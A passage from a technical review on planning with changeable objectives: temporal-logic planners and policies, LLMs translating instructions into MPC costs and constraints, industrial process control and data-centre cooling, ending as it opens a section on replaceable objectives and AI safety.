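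Ye, Hou and colleagues' *Zero-Shot Signal Temporal Logic Planning with Disjunctive Branch Selection* (2026) changes the map as well as the formula. Its planner splits a rule containing "or" into separate branches, picks one that looks easy to reach on the current map, and generates a trajectory for it in about a second. The planner satisfied between 48% and 77% of the rules, depending on the map's size and the robot's dynamics. Choosing the branch this way instead of at random raised success by 4 to 7 percentage points in five of the six settings and lowered it by 1 point in the sixth. Splitting can discard valid plans. For example, a robot that moves back and forth between two adjoining rooms satisfies "always be in room A or room B" but neither "always be in A" nor "always be in B".

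*Generalizable Multi-Agent Planning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications via Diffusion* (2026) trains a diffusion model for several robots without using the formula, then steers the model's samples towards satisfying it at test time. A user can choose how to combine the predicates in the formula, but the set of predicates is fixed before training.

### Policies that follow formulas

A trained policy can also follow a formula it has never seen, if the formula's basic conditions are familiar. The policy in *DeepLTL* (2024) practises on random sequences of conditions to reach and avoid. Given a new LTL formula, it works as follows:

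1. The software turns the formula into an automaton.
2. It lists the paths through the automaton that satisfy the formula, and converts each into a sequence of conditions to reach and avoid.
3. The policy's value function estimates which sequence is most likely to succeed.
4. The policy pursues that sequence until the automaton changes state, and the software then chooses again.

DeepLTL replans at the level of the rule, without a dynamics model. It succeeded in 86% to 100% of episodes on 16 complex formulas in three environments.

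Unfamiliar combinations of conditions are harder. In *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026) trained policies in a simulated warehouse on goals that combined at most two conditions at once, then tested them on goals that combined three. Across six formulas, DeepLTL's success rate ranged from 4% to 78%. Their method, StructLTL, explicitly represents the logical structure and achieved 77% to 97%.

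Policies can be short-sighted too. In another of their environments, entering a purple zone makes every green zone disappear. On three tasks where this mattered, a policy that pursued one subgoal at a time succeeded in 49% to 65% of episodes, while StructLTL, which takes later subgoals into account, succeeded in 92% to 94%.

None of these studies tests a planner and a policy on the same new formulas. Meng and Fan adapted two of their environments from one that DeepLTL uses, but their formulas have time windows and DeepLTL's do not, so the 45% and the 86% to 100% aren't comparable. The clearer difference is in what a user can ask for. DeepLTL and StructLTL accept new arrangements of a fixed list of conditions, and they need a function that reports which conditions hold in each state. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026) addresses the case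 where that function is unknown, but its tasks still differ only in how they arrange the conditions. A planner with a dynamics model can take a new deadline, a new zone or a clearance of 0.7 metres instead of 0.5, provided its model predicts the quantities involved. The drawback is that its search takes seconds or minutes.

### What robustness guarantees when the model is wrong

A plan's robustness is calculated from the predicted trajectory. In the docking example, a score of 0.20 means the real robot will satisfy the rule if it stays less than 0.20 metres from its predicted position at every step. Robustness therefore works like the margin in constraint tightening, and an engineer who knows a bound on the prediction error can require ρ to exceed it. Without such a bound, even a high score does not guarantee that the real robot will satisfy the rule.

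Errors build up over a plan, so later steps need larger margins. With an error of 6 centimetres per step, the robot stays well clear of the obstacle at step 2 but can miss the dock at step 4.

A plan with a positive robustness score can still fail if the robot is delayed, because robustness measures margins in space, not time. Suppose the robot must reach the dock by step 4 but runs one step late. At step 4 it is still 1.1 metres from the dock, and its robustness has dropped from 0.20 to −0.80. A planner can protect against this by planning for an earlier deadline than the real one.

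The score also doesn't measure what happens between samples. If the obstacle were 0.2 metres to the side of the path, midway between steps 2 and 3, the robot would be 0.54 metres from it at both steps. The rule would count as satisfied even though the robot passed 0.2 metres from the obstacle.

Ye and colleagues' results show how much the robot's dynamics can matter. Their planner has no dynamics model, and a separate controller follows the trajectory it generates. On the smallest maps, 77% of runs satisfied the rule when the robot could accelerate in any direction, but only 49% did when it had to steer like a unicycle. Yet the reported average robustness was higher for the unicycle, at 2.03 against 1.39. A robot can have a high average score and still fail often, so a test should also count how often it breaks the rule.

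Raman and colleagues' proof that their MPC satisfies the formula also assumes exact predictions of outside disturbances, such as the weather around a heated building. *Reactive Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Raman, Donze and colleagues, 2015) later addressed environments that may act against the controller. Its method searches for disturbances that would make a proposed plan violate the formula, then uses them to find a better plan. This protects the plan against the disturbances in the model, but not against errors in the model.

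## Can language models turn instructions into costs for a planner?

Few people who use a robot can write a cost function or an STL formula. A large language model (LLM) can write one from an ordinary sentence, and a planner can use it without further training. Most systems that do this follow similar steps:

1. The user gives an instruction, such as "carry the cup but stay away from the laptop".
2. The software adds a description of the robot, the objects in view and the cost terms that the LLM may use.
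3. The LLM returns code, or values for a fixed set of weights and limits.
4. The software checks the format, and may also run the cost in simulation or ask the user to confirm it.
5. An MPC planner searches for actions that minimize the cost, and replans as the robot moves.

LLMs are slow, but they don't have to run at every step. In *CoRAL* (Cicek, Er and Oguz, 2026), an LLM revises the cost about once a second, the planner replans ten times a second, and a low-level controller adjusts the joints a thousand times a second.

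### Carrying a cup past a laptop

The instruction about the cup leaves a lot open. It gives no distance, doesn't specify whether passing above the laptop is allowed, and doesn't mention that the cup is full. A good translation could charge the following cost for each second until the cup arrives:

$$\ell = 1 + 2\cdot\mathbf 1\{\theta>10^\circ\}\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad d\ge 0.2.$$

Here θ is the cup's tilt and *d* is its horizontal distance from the laptop in metres. If *d* were the straight-line distance, a cup 30 cm above the keyboard would satisfy the limit.

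Suppose the planner compares three plans. The last three columns give their total costs under the good translation and two faulty ones.

| Plan | Seconds | Seconds near laptop | Seconds tilted | Good translation | No tilt term | Weak penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over the laptop, upright | 4 | 2 | 0 | Ruled out | Ruled out | 6 |
| Around it, upright | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Around it, tilted | 6 | 0 | 3 | 12 | 6 | 12 |

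Without the tilt term, the planner saves a second by tilting the cup and spills the water. In the last column, the LLM has replaced the distance limit with a penalty of 1 point per second near the laptop. Crossing the laptop adds a 2-point penalty but saves 3 seconds, so the robot carries the water over it. Any penalty above 1.5 points per second would have prevented this.

Weak penalties are a practical problem because planners such as MPPI can't impose limits on states directly. *LVLM-MPC Collaboration for Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives its constraint penalties a coefficient of 100 so that they act almost like hard limits. Cicek and colleagues found that their LLM sometimes weighted one term 1,000 times as heavily as another, so the lighter term had almost no effect on the plan. To reduce such imbalances, they told the LLM to justify its weights and keep them in a similar range, typically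 0.1 to 10.

An LLM can also supply limits that the user didn't mention. Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, query an LLM about each object in the scene and what the robot is holding. If the robot is holding a cup of water and there is a laptop in the scene, the LLM returns three constraints: the robot must not move the cup above the laptop, must be cautious near it, and must limit the cup's rotation. The software extends the laptop's shape upwards to create a forbidden region, and a control barrier function keeps the gripper out. If the robot is holding a dry sponge, it is allowed to pass over the laptop.

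### Three early systems

*Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (Yu, Gileadi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first of these systems to use MPC for a wide range of skills. The system calls GPT-4 twice. The first call uses a template to expand the instruction into a detailed description of the motion. The second turns that description into weights and target values for ready-made reward terms, such as body height. A planner built on the physics simulator MuJoCo then optimizes the reward.

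Yu and colleagues tested the method on 17 simulated tasks, nine with a four-legged robot and eight with an arm and a many-fingered hand. It reliably solved 90% of them, compared with 50% for Code as Policies, in which an LLM writes programs that call ready-made skills. Users could also correct the robot as it moved, and they taught the four-legged robot to stand up and moonwalk with four successive instructions.

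*VoxPoser* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) defines costs over space instead of setting the weights of fixed terms. GPT-4 writes code that locates objects with a vision model and fills a grid of 100 × 100 × 100 cells with values. For "open the top drawer and watch out for the vase", cells near the handle attract the gripper and cells near the vase repel it. The code stays the same throughout each subtask, so the planner can replan five times a second without calling GPT-4 again. The designers chose in advance to give attraction twice the weight of repulsion, so "watch out for" is a soft cost.

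On five real-world tasks, VoxPoser succeeded in 88% of trials, or 70% when someone disturbed the scene. An LLM with ready-made skills succeeded in 24% of trials, or 0% with disturbances. In simulation, when given new instructions about unfamiliar objects and positions, VoxPoser succeeded 65% of the time on tasks that involved moving objects and 77% on tasks with spatial constraints. A network trained to produce cost maps scored 0% on both.

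*ReKep* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) has a vision-language model write constraints instead of costs. Software marks candidate points on a camera image, such as a teapot's handle and spout, and GPT-4o writes Python functions of their positions. A constraint holds when its function is zero or less. Some constraints apply at the end of a stage, such as having the spout above the cup. Others apply throughout the stage, such as keeping the teapot upright. The first faulty translation of the cup instruction was missing this second kind of term.

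ReKep succeeded in 44% of trials on seven real-world tasks, including pouring tea and folding clothes, compared with 10% for VoxPoser. The planner can return to an earlier stage if someone takes an object out of the gripper, but ReKep succeeded in only 27% of trials on three tasks in which the researchers moved objects during execution.

### Revising the cost

Newer systems let the model revise a cost after a planner has tried it. Lu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Objectives as Policies*, give GPT-5.6 a library of 12 cost terms, such as the distance between two points or whether the gripper is holding an object. The model divides the task into stages and chooses terms, weights and a completion condition for each. After the model reviews its draft, MPPI tries the result in a simulated copy of the scene. If the attempt fails, the model receives measurements from six moments during the attempt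 and writes a new version.

In one trial, the robot had to put an eraser on a box and let go. The last stage of the model's program still included a term for holding the eraser, so the robot never released it. The next revision removed the term, and the robot completed the task. An engineer could have found this mistake by reading the program.

Across four tasks, 50% of first drafts worked without self-review and 65% worked with it, but with only 40 trials, this difference could be due to chance. With up to two revisions after self-review, at least one attempt worked in 90% of trials. That figure would have been about 92% if each revision had the same chance of success as a first attempt at that task. The result therefore doesn't show that the feedback helped more than fresh drafts would have.

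Removing the library had a clearer effect, lowering first-attempt success from 65% to 35%. But the library limits the model to those 12 terms. CoRAL's LLM can write any term that uses the available measurements. It also revises the cost while the robot is working, and adjusts the planner's estimates of mass and friction when objects don't move as predicted. The table compares these systems in two sets of simulated tests, with ten trials per task.

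| Method | Source of the objective | Cicek and colleagues, six tasks | Lu and colleagues, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives as Policies | Model chooses terms and revises them in simulation | – | 90% |
| CoRAL | Model writes terms and revises them during the task | 83% | 78% |
| ReKep | Model writes constraints on points | – | 43% |
| Language to Rewards | Model sets weights and targets | 48% | 28% |
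| Expert, one cost per task | Person | 68% | – |
| Expert, one cost per phase | Person | 95% | – |
| π0.5 | Policy follows the instruction directly | 35% | 25% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Policy follows the instruction directly | 33% | 0% |

Lu and colleagues had to reconstruct CoRAL partly from its published description, so its score in their tests may not reflect the original system.

### Separating wrong costs from failed searches

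A robot can fail because the cost is wrong or because the planner fails even with a good one. Replacing the generated cost with one written by a person can help distinguish these causes. In the ReKep experiments, using human-written constraints raised success from 44% to 69%, so 31% of trials still failed. The largest share of ReKep's failures came from losing track of the marked points, often because something blocked the camera's view. Poor choices of points and mistakes by GPT-4o also caused a considerable share, while the optimizer caused few.

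Cicek and colleagues also replaced the outputs of other parts of their system, CoRAL, with true values. CoRAL alone succeeded in 5 of 10 trials at pushing a cutting board to the table's edge and picking it up. It still succeeded in 5 when given the true mass and friction, but in 7 when given the true object positions and 8 when given both. Perception was therefore a bigger problem than estimating mass and friction on this task, although ten trials allow only a rough comparison. They also found that the conditions for moving between stages were ambiguous or incomplete in fewer than 10% of trials.

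The planner's model can also limit performance. VoxPoser at first opened a simulated door in only 7% of attempts. It then learned a dynamics model from less than three minutes of interaction, using its original trajectories to guide exploration, and succeeded in 88%. On real hardware, Lu and colleagues tested only programs that had worked in simulation, and 80% of runs succeeded. Most failures on three of the four tasks came from poor grasps, probably because the estimated friction was wrong. For example, a cup slipped out of the real gripper when the planner had predicted a firm grasp.

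Some failures don't fit neatly into either category. When Yu and colleagues removed the motion description from Language to Rewards, the code for opening a drawer often rewarded an open drawer but not moving the hand to the handle. That reward describes the goal correctly, and a planner that searched far enough ahead could use it. A planner with a short horizon also needs a reward for moving the hand to the handle.

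### Driving and buildings

In driving, the LLM usually adjusts an existing cost function. *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Martinez-Baselga, Mustafa and Alonso-Mora, 2026) uses GPT-4o mini to set six weights and a target speed for an MPPI planner. The LLM cannot change a large fixed penalty on trajectories with a high risk of collision. Before the new settings take effect, the passenger reads a plain-language description of the change and can correct it. The passenger can make further requests while the car is moving.

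GPT-4o mini changed the planner's weights sensibly, but the car didn't always drive accordingly. When the passenger said "I'm feeling dizzy", the model raised the penalties on acceleration and fast steering. Yet in the simulated lane merge, the car's average acceleration was 0.25 m/s², compared with 0.22 m/s² after the passenger felt better and asked for normal driving, and its average steering was also slightly faster. A passenger could have approved an accurate description of the new weights and still had a less comfortable ride, so a useful check would also simulate the resulting motion.

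In another test, the LLM was wrongly told that the car had safely joined its lane and faced no immediate risk of collision. It chose weights for rapid acceleration, which fit the description. But the car had not merged yet, and the fixed penalty didn't prevent it from hitting another vehicle in the simulation.

Restricting what the LLM can edit prevents some errors. The system in *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Systems with On-Board Deployed Large Language Models* (2025) tells its LLM to use only the exact names of existing weights and limits. *Language-Guided Terrain-Adaptive Neural MPC for Autonomous Traversal of Articulated Tracked Robots* (2026) lets an LLM adjust a tracked robot's costs and control limits as the terrain changes, subject to safety checks.

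If a safety filter relies on a value function, that function must change when the constraint changes. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) describes a method that updates constraints from spoken or written feedback during a task and reuses earlier results to speed up the new safety calculation.

Work on buildings is at an earlier stage. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026), a review of heating, ventilation and air conditioning, rates combining LLMs with MPC as suitable only for research, with evidence only from simulation.

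### Translating rules into temporal logic

For rules about time and order, an LLM can write a logical formula instead of a cost. Small mistakes matter here because the planner will enforce whatever the formula states. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonSTL*, give the example of an aircraft that must be above 10,000 feet and flying at 200 knots or more at some moment within half an hour. In metres, metres per second and seconds, this becomes

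$$F_{[0,1800]}\big(\text{altitude}>3048\;\wedge\;\text{speed}\ge 102.89\big).$$

If a language model copied the number 10,000 from an instruction into a formula that uses metres, without converting the units, the formula would require an altitude of 10 kilometres. In *ReasonSTL*, the language model therefore works out the structure of the rule and passes unit conversions and other arithmetic to ordinary software. Its benchmark contains 28,880 instructions in English and Chinese, and 73% of them need at least one such calculation. The benchmark scores the structure of a formula separately from the complete formula, because a translation can have the right operators but the wrong deadline.

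A syntax check can't detect errors of meaning. *VerifyLLM* (2025) checks LTL formulas with a program called Spot and lets the LLM correct errors up to three times. In its simplified example, "Heat water, add tea, serve" becomes

$$F(\text{heat water})\wedge F(\text{add tea})\wedge F(\text{serve}).$$

This formula is valid, but it requires only that each step happen eventually, so a robot could serve the tea before heating the water. Testing the formula on a trajectory with the steps in the wrong order would expose the mistake.

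*T3 Planner* (2025) relies on people familiar with formal methods to check the syntax and meaning of its translations. This is practical for a research dataset but not for someone giving a household robot a new instruction. In *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026) replace free text generation with a series of questions that have predefined answers. Their method takes advantage of LTL's fixed syntax and is meant to run on a robot with limited computing power, but a wrong answer could still produce a valid formula with the wrong meaning.

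### Policies that take the instruction directly

Vision-language-action policies such as π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT follow instructions without translating them into costs. In the two sets of tests above, π0.5 did well at picking up and placing objects but poorly at other kinds of manipulation. On four tasks that involved pushing or flipping objects, Cicek and colleagues' planner succeeded in 30 of 40 trials, π0.5 in 3 and OpenVLA-OFT in 1. In Lu and colleagues' tests, π0.5 succeeded in all 10 pick-and-place trials and none of the other 30, while OpenVLA-OFT failed all 40.

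These results show that a planner can do unfamiliar tasks that a trained policy can't, but they don't show that an explicit cost is always better. Neither group fine-tuned the policies on the new tasks, and the planners had three-dimensional models of the objects and estimates of their positions. When Cicek and colleagues replaced the position tracker with a vision-language model, their system failed every trial.

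An explicit cost is easier to inspect and correct than a direct policy. An engineer can read the cost, run it in simulation before the robot moves, or change a distance from 0.2 to 0.3 metres without affecting anything else. With a direct policy, a user can only reword the instruction or retrain the network. The filter that Tabbara and colleagues trained has a similar drawback, because it feeds a phrase such as "avoid the milk box and the wine bottle" into a network and produces no formula that a person could check.

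Software can also check a request without information about the whole task. In *Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs* (2026), the language model for a pouring robot can only make requests in a fixed format. The robot carries out a motion only after the software confirms that the motion avoids collisions and that the arm can perform it.

### Limits nobody named

A missing cost term is harder to find than a wrong one because it appears in neither the program nor its plain-language description. A direct policy may have an advantage here, because if people kept cups upright in its training demonstrations, it may do the same without anyone stating the rule.

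Designers can protect against some omissions by adding general terms to every task. Lu and colleagues penalize large contact forces and any movement of objects that the model hasn't listed as movable. This would discourage a robot from knocking over a vase nobody mentioned. But their simulator treats every object as rigid, so the penalties would not apply to water spilling from a tilted cup. Brunke and colleagues' questions to the LLM would cover the spill, but only because the designers included rotation among the kinds of constraint it can return.

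Other preferences are hard to put into words. Yu and colleagues give the example of asking a robot to "walk gracefully". *DEMONSTRATE* (2025) learns costs and constraints from demonstrations instead, then uses language to select among them and generalize to new tasks. This can capture habits nobody thought to describe, but someone has to demonstrate them first.

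## What does industrial process control show about changing targets and limits?

For about 50 years, operators of refineries and chemical plants have given running planners new targets by typing in numbers. Engineers at Shell Oil first used their version of model predictive control (MPC), called *dynamic matrix control* (DMC), in 1973. *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology* (Qin and Badgwell, 2003) reports that vendors had installed more than 4,600 MPC applications by 1999. The total is approximate because each vendor decided what to count as an application.

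The original DMC could not handle limits systematically. In 1983, Shell engineers presented a version that treated limits as explicit constraints, but it had no clear way to recover when no plan satisfied all of them. Later products, including DMC-plus, let engineers rank targets or limits by priority.

Limits matter so much in this industry because a unit is usually most profitable when it runs very close to several of them. Suppose a product must be at least 98.8% pure. If its purity varies by 0.3 points either way, the operator has to aim for 99.1%. A controller that cuts the variation to 0.1 points lets the operator aim for 98.9%, which takes less energy.

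### From plant test to controller

A distillation column separates a mixture by boiling it. Steam heats the bottom, vapour rises and condenses at the top, and part of the condensed liquid, the *reflux*, flows back down. Engineers divide the column's variables into three groups. *Controlled variables* are the results they care about, such as the purity of the top product. *Manipulated variables* are those the controller can adjust, such as reflux and steam. *Disturbance variables*, such as the feed's flow rate, affect the column, but the controller cannot adjust them.

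To build the model, engineers change each manipulated variable 8 to 15 times and record what happens. The test runs day and night for 5 to 15 days. DMC stores each response as a list of numbers, where $s_i$ is the change in the output *i* steps after a one-unit change in the input. For a column that starts at rest, the predicted change after *n* steps is

$$y_n-y_0=\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i\,\Delta u_{n-i},$$

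where $\Delta u_m$ is the change the controller makes to the input at step *m*. Suppose one extra tonne of reflux per hour raises purity by 0.05, 0.12 and 0.17 points after 10, 20 and 30 minutes. If the controller cuts reflux by 2 tonnes per hour now and by another 3 in ten minutes, purity will have fallen by 2 × 0.17 + 3 × 0.12 = 0.70 points after half an hour.

At every cycle, most products compare the latest measurement with the prediction and add the difference to all future predictions. If purity is 0.1 points lower than predicted, the controller lowers its whole forecast by 0.1. This correction lets a stable process settle on a new target even when the model is somewhat wrong.

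Plants arrange their controllers in layers. A plant-wide optimizer sets economic goals about once a day, and a local optimizer refines them for each unit about once an hour. MPC runs about once a minute and sends its outputs to *PID controllers*, simple feedback loops that each hold one measurement at its target.

MPC usually has two stages. A steady-state optimizer first chooses where the process should settle, and a dynamic controller works out how to get there. Qin and Badgwell explain that nearly all the products they surveyed repeat the first stage at every cycle, because an operator or a disturbance may have changed the problem. DMC-plus also penalizes plans whose final inputs differ from the new steady state. This penalty acts much like a terminal value function, but it can't become outdated when the target changes because the controller recomputes the steady state each cycle.

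### A lower purity target and a tighter steam limit

Let *P* be the purity of the top product and *B* the percentage of that product's main component left in the liquid at the bottom. Suppose the plant test showed that, once the column settles,

$$\Delta P=0.2\,\Delta L-0.4\,\Delta S,\qquad \Delta B=0.2\,\Delta L-0.5\,\Delta S,$$

where *L* is reflux and *S* is steam, both in tonnes per hour. The controller must keep *P* at or above its target and *B* at or below 1.0%, using as little steam as possible. The operator lowers the purity target from 99.0% to 98.8%, and later limits steam to 17 tonnes per hour.

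| Operator's setting | Priority | Reflux | Steam | Purity | Left at bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target 99.0% | – | 50 | 20 | 99.0% | 1.0% |
| Target 98.8% | – | 45 | 18 | 98.8% | 1.0% |
| Target 98.8%, steam at most 17 | Bottom limit first | 42.5 | 17 | 98.7% | 1.0% |
| Target 98.8%, steam at most 17 | Purity first | 43 | 17 | 98.8% | 1.1% |
| Target 98.8%, steam at most 17 | Equal squared penalties | 42.75 | 17 | 98.75% | 1.05% |

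Lowering the purity target saves 2 tonnes of steam per hour. After the change, the controller recomputes the steady state and then the sequence of moves towards it, while the model, the tuning and the ranking stay fixed.

With the steam limit at 17, the controller can't meet both the purity and bottom composition requirements. It can always keep to the steam limit because it sets the steam flow directly, but the other two depend on how the column responds. With equal penalties, the controller misses both slightly, the drawback that led vendors to add ranking to slack variables. DMC-plus handles the two requirements in order of priority, so it misses the lower-ranked one. The operator's new steam limit therefore affects whichever product an engineer ranked lower, perhaps years earlier.

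### Small errors in a coupled process

Cutting steam by 1 tonne per hour without changing the bottom composition requires cutting reflux by 2.5 tonnes per hour. The lower reflux reduces purity by 0.5 points and the lower steam raises it by 0.4, for a net loss of 0.1. Because this is a small difference between two large effects, a modest model error can change it a lot. If reflux changed purity by 0.18 points per tonne instead of the modelled 0.20, the net loss would be only 0.05. At 0.16, it would be zero. Below 0.16, purity would rise when the controller's model predicted a fall, and the controller's corrections would move purity further from its target.

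Real columns can be more sensitive. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026) uses a standard simulated column in which holding the bottom composition constant reduces the effect of reflux on top purity by a factor of about 36, compared with 5 in the example above. By the same arithmetic, an error of less than 3% in one number could reverse the predicted effect. Commercial controllers avoid the resulting erratic moves by penalizing large adjustments or by giving up independent control of outputs that respond almost identically.

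Equipment changes can cause model errors long after the plant test. A new target can also cause them, because most industrial models are linear and describe the process best near the conditions of the test. Engineers often take the logarithm of compositions to make their responses more linear. *Model Predictive Control in Industry* (Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues, 2015) describes paper machine controllers that switch between models and tuning settings when the machine changes to a paper of a different weight.

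### Clamped limits and switched-off controllers

A planner that accepts any new limit can end up with so many that it has no choices left. In *Switching off*, Boder describes a refinery where operators had turned off the optimizer for a large cracking unit. Over time, they had narrowed the permitted ranges of most flows, temperatures and pressures until there was almost nothing left to optimize. Boder, a consultant who installs such systems, says this *clamping* is the most common problem he has seen with multivariable controllers.

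Clamping could easily go unnoticed in the distillation example because the column would still meet all its requirements. If an operator had once set a minimum reflux of 49 tonnes per hour, lowering the purity target to 98.8% would save 0.4 tonnes of steam per hour instead of 2. Some sites prevent clamping by letting operators change only essential limits. Boder notes that few sites do this, and that it also restricts what good operators can do.

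Operators also switch controllers off when a constraint they care about is missing or when they don't understand a move. Forbes and colleagues give an example from a paper dryer, where two steam pressures control the paper's moisture at two points. When the second pressure reaches its limit, MPC lets the first moisture reading drift below its target to bring the second reading closer to its target. Two separate PID loops would keep the first reading on target, so an operator used to them may think MPC is malfunctioning, although it is following its objective correctly. At Saudi Aramco, which has more than 100 MPC controllers, engineers saw clearly better use of them at sites where operators had attended basic training.

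Some controllers turn themselves off. DMC-plus does this if it loses a critical measurement or if its plan ends too far from the steady-state target. This is safer than acting on bad information, but the plant then runs on its simpler control loops alone.

### Use, maintenance and benefits

In a 2010 survey cited by Forbes and colleagues, 33% of MPC users in Japan called dealing with declining performance a major problem. Newer tools reduce this work by testing the plant while MPC keeps running. At one Saudi Aramco refinery, such a test moved seven inputs at once and took about four days, much less time than the original test. Engineers still had to check the new models before using them, because an automatically fitted model can fit the data well but still be physically wrong.

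The financial benefits are harder to establish. Qin and Badgwell cite early savings of $150,000 a year on a refinery column and $220,000 a year in energy on two columns at a PVC plant. Rawlings, in *MPC*, lists a reported profit increase of $16 million a year from 2008. The companies produced these figures themselves, without controlled comparisons. Oil & Gas Journal's *SPECIAL REPORT* on maintaining advanced controllers cites a survey that found economic assessment of such systems was still ad hoc. After a few years, changes in the plant also make it hard to estimate how it would have performed without MPC.

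Process control provides strong evidence that people can change a planner's targets during operation. However, *Interactive Visualization for Diagnosis of Industrial Model Predictive Controllers* notes that papers about the day-to-day problems of plant engineers and operators are rare, so there is little evidence about how often those changes go wrong.

### Google's server floors

Learned models can fill the same role with much less preparation. Lazic, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, let a controller vary the fans and water valves on a Google server floor at random, within safe ranges, for three hours. They fitted a linear model to the results and used it to search for a new plan every 30 seconds.

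The plans had to stay within hard limits on fan speed, valve position and how quickly either could change. Temperature and air pressure had targets, with a squared penalty for missing them. When the researchers changed the temperature target during a run, temperatures moved quickly to the new value with little overshoot. The controller also updated its model whenever a prediction was unusually poor, so the model was not completely frozen.

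The same approach worked with two objectives. The existing PID controllers regulated the air leaving each cooling unit, because the temperature along the server racks responds slowly and depends on several units. With the same targets as the PID controllers, MPC cost 6% less to run. When it controlled the temperature at the racks directly, it cost about 9% less. The MPC tests lasted only about a day each. The researchers compared periods when conditions were close to their targets, but they couldn't control the weather or the servers' workload.

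Variety in the training data again mattered more than quantity. A model trained on a week of ordinary operation had 56 times as much data as the three-hour model, but its controller cost 7% more to run under comparable conditions. Ordinary operation keeps temperatures steady, so a model can learn little from that data about what the fans and valves do.

### Choosing among 100,000 cooling actions

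Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, describe a system called BCOOLER that DeepMind and Google built for larger cooling plants. It has no policy network, and it doesn't simulate trajectories either. Its neural networks take the plant's current state and a possible action, and predict energy use and 24 constrained measurements over the next 15 minutes. Every five minutes, BCOOLER chooses an action as follows:

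1. It generates about 100,000 combinations of settings that obey 59 rules about permitted actions.
2. Ten networks make predictions for each combination. Let μ be their average prediction of a measurement and σ their standard deviation.
3. For a measurement with an upper limit *u*, BCOOLER keeps only actions with μ + σ ≤ *u*.
4. It usually picks the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use, after a penalty for uncertainty. In 5% of decisions, it tries a promising but uncertain action instead.

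Suppose the networks predict that the supply water will peak at 44.2°F, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The action passes if the limit is 45°F and fails if an operator lowers it to 44.5°F. Lowering the limit doesn't require retraining because the networks predict the temperature itself, not whether it exceeds a particular limit. A limit on a measurement the networks don't predict would require a new output and more training.

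Luo and colleagues thought it would be hard to build a policy network whose outputs satisfied so many interacting constraints. One constraint was a nested formula of six quantities, some of which could change during operation. Search let them keep the constraints outside the network and check them one by one.

But BCOOLER had no ranking of its constraints to use when they conflicted. At times, no action satisfied every constraint, and control returned to the building's rule-based system. The researchers then worked with Trane, the company that managed the controls, to find and relax the conflicting constraints. The 15-minute predictions were also too short to account for a rule that chillers may not switch on or off more than once every two hours, so hand-written rules chose how many chillers to run.

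In two three-month experiments, BCOOLER alternated daily with Trane's rule-based controller and used 9% and 13% less energy. It broke the observation limits about as often as the rule-based controller. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that these were two field experiments, not a broad, lasting deployment. Chillers gradually lose efficiency as dirt and mineral deposits build up, and suddenly regain it when cleaned, so BCOOLER retrained its networks every day.

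Learning can also reduce the engineering work. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) ran each approach for a month in an occupied house. They estimate that another house would need about five days of control work for MPC and two for reinforcement learning, plus four days of installation for either. MPC saved 18.1% of heating energy and reinforcement learning 20.9%, but the uncertainty was far larger than the difference. The reinforcement learning controller also kept the house cooler, which led to three complaints of discomfort. Both controllers plan with learned models, so the experiment compares two ways of setting up a planner rather than a planner with a policy.

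### Setpoint changes in reactor tests

*Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes* (2024) tested policies in a simulated chemical reactor with concentration setpoints outside their training range. An ordinary reinforcement learning policy tracked these setpoints poorly. A policy that adjusted the settings of a built-in PID controller tracked them better, and also outperformed a PID controller with fixed settings. Feedback inside a policy can therefore help it reach unfamiliar targets without planning.

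Constraints seem to be harder for policies. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) reports that standard reinforcement learning had difficulty finding a suitable policy for a reactor with several hard constraints. Using reinforcement learning to tune the plant's existing step-by-step operating recipes worked better.

Other tests provide weaker evidence about the choice between planning and policies. *PC-Gym* (2024) compares three reinforcement learning algorithms with MPC on setpoint tracking, but its MPC controller has a perfect state estimate, which no real plant provides. *GP--RL--MPC* (2026) repeatedly changes a reactor's target concentration, but it gives the controllers the future targets, whereas an operator's decision to change a target would be unexpected. None of these studies retrains a policy for a new limit and compares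 it with a planner that receives the same limit.

Rebello, Fontana and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time optimization with online learning for pressure swing adsorption*, simulated a plant that separates methane from carbon dioxide. A neural network predicts how the plant will perform once it settles, and an optimizer uses those predictions to search for the best settings. The researchers gave the optimizer five different combinations of objectives and constraints in a row without retraining the network. The plant satisfied all the constraints after settling, and the network's predictions were off by at most 1.7 percentage points. During some moves between operating points, however, purity fell below its limit for several cycles. The network predicts only settled performance, so the optimizer could not check the path between operating points, a task that a dynamic controller handles in a refinery.

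A change in the plant caused much more trouble than a change of objective. When the share of carbon dioxide in the feed rose from 40% to 50%, methane purity dropped from 92.3% to 76.9%. The feed's composition was not an input to the network, so changing the objective could not correct the prediction. The researchers collected 43 new samples near the current settings and fine-tuned the network, and the next optimization raised purity to 90.3%.

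## Does a replaceable objective make an AI system easier to keep safe?

Refinery operators can type a new limit into a running planner, and some researchers want far more capable AI systems to work the same way. Yann LeCun, in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), proposes an agent that uses MPC with a learned world model. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and now chairs AMI Labs, a company that develops such agents. The agent's cost for a predicted state *s* is

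$$C(s)=\sum_i u_i\,IC_i(s)+\sum_j v_j\,TC_j(s).$$

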